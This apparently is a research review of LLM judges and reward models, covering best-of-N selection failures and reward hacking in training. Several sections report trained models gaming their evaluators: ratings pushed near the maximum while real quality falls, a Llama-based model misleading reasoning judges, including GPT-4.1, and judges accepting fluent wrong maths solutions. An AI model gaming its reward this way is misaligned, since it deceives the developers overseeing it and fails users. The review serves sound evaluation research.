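A judge's scores can correlate well with quality even if the judge can't pick the best answer to a prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes four answers to one prompt with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the developer has to choose at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

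Suppose we add a harder prompt whose four answers are each worth 0.50 less, and the judge gives 80 to every answer to the first prompt and 30 to every answer to the second. Across all eight answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with quality because the prompt with better answers gets the higher scores. But the scores don't help us choose an answer to either prompt, since all four answers to each prompt get the same score.

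Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing its top-rated answer achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

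Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and rated two answers to the same prompt equally 67% of the time. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, which reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could often identify the better answer in a direct comparison even when its ratings were too coarse to separate the two.

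Comparing answers directly did not always help when there were four of them. In an analysis with incomplete comparisons, it raised GPT-5's share of the possible improvement from 21% to 51%. In a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the tokens used, it did worse than separate ratings. Results also varied widely by judge. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 got 69% of the possible improvement with separate ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B got only 19%.

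Scalar reward models, which Landesberg did not test, avoid some of these problems by design. They almost never give ties, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it trains them to rank those answers, as best-of-N requires. Easy comparisons can still make any evaluator look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

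### Training against a scalar reward model

The standard evidence on reward hacking of scalar models comes from a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one reward model in place of human labellers and trained other reward models on its choices. They could then train a model to raise its score from one of the others and check how the first reward model scored it. As the trained model moved away from the original, its score from the first reward model rose and then fell. The usual measure of this movement is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the original did.

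Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the effect of the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained scalar models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. The achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

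While *K* is smaller than log *M*, further optimisation improves the answers. Beyond that point, the reward model provides no more useful information, and further optimisation risks exploiting its errors. Because of the logarithm, the achievable improvement grows slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

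A developer can also collect new feedback on the changed model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Training against a judge

Two judges with nearly the same benchmark accuracy can also give very different training results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B, a generative reward model, with Qwen3 14B, a general model with no training as a judge. Their accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on three benchmarks, including a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. When each judge was used to train a copy of Qwen3 8B, the rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the copy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

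The judges' explanations differed more than their accuracy. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 20% for Qwen3 14B. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone upset after a bad presentation, but only because the reply contains a bulleted list. A model trained with that judge could learn to write more lists instead of being more sympathetic. Two judges are too few to prove that bad reasons caused the decline, but checking a judge's reasons may reveal a risk that measuring its accuracy would miss.

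In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train with. They used GPT-OSS 120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to reproduce its ratings. Some gave a rating immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. They then used the judges to train three small chat models.

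Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. The training judge's ratings rose almost to the maximum while the reference judge's ratings fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither adding a KL divergence penalty nor giving the judge written criteria for each prompt prevented it. Like scalar reward models, non-reasoning judges give a number without reasoning, but the study included no scalar reward models.

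When models were trained with reasoning judges, the reference judge's ratings kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers of a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, it was scoring well by misleading the judge instead of helping the user. The same behaviour worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts. This small model scored 89.6% on those prompts, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions did not prevent the behaviour. A high score from a strong judge is therefore not enough to show that training succeeded. A second judge can miss the problem too, although OpenAI made both judges here.

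The reasoning judges' advantage also depended on how the researchers trained them. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the reference judge, led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. Judges that reasoned only briefly also led to reward hacking, though it was less severe with medium-length reasoning. Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test did not predict reward hacking well. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had slightly higher agreement (0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.86).

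Comparing answers in pairs gave the same pattern as rating them but took about six times as long, which makes pairwise judges slow to use in reinforcement learning.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned from prompted judges that said whether a solution was correct, without reasoning or seeing the right answer. The results for the smaller model with three Qwen 2.5 judges were:

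| Judge | Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one, at the start | Model's accuracy, before and after | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74% | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 98% |
| 3B | 84% | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 82% |
| 7B | 89% | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 37% |

In the last column, 0% means the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as at the start, or a smaller one, and 100% means it accepts all of them. Most of the wrong solutions it accepted were fluent and looked ordinary. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

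None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised accuracy by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its gain. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward.

Wang's results do not fit well with the theory that the gap in ability between the judge and the model determines how quickly the model exploits the judge. The smaller model with the 3B judge had a larger gap than the larger model with the 7B judge, but it reached 50% exploitation 3.5 times sooner. More accurate judges were exploited less deeply, and within each of three model families the larger judge resisted exploitation better. Size predicted exploitation poorly across families, since exploitation of judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%. Twelve combinations are too few to separate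 the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap.

The evidence for scalar reward models is similar. Wang reports that Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger reward models, while the models being trained exploited them to about the same extent whether they had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. For both kinds of evaluator, using a stronger evaluator seems to protect against over-optimisation more than training a weaker model does, although Wang's judges were small and did not reason.
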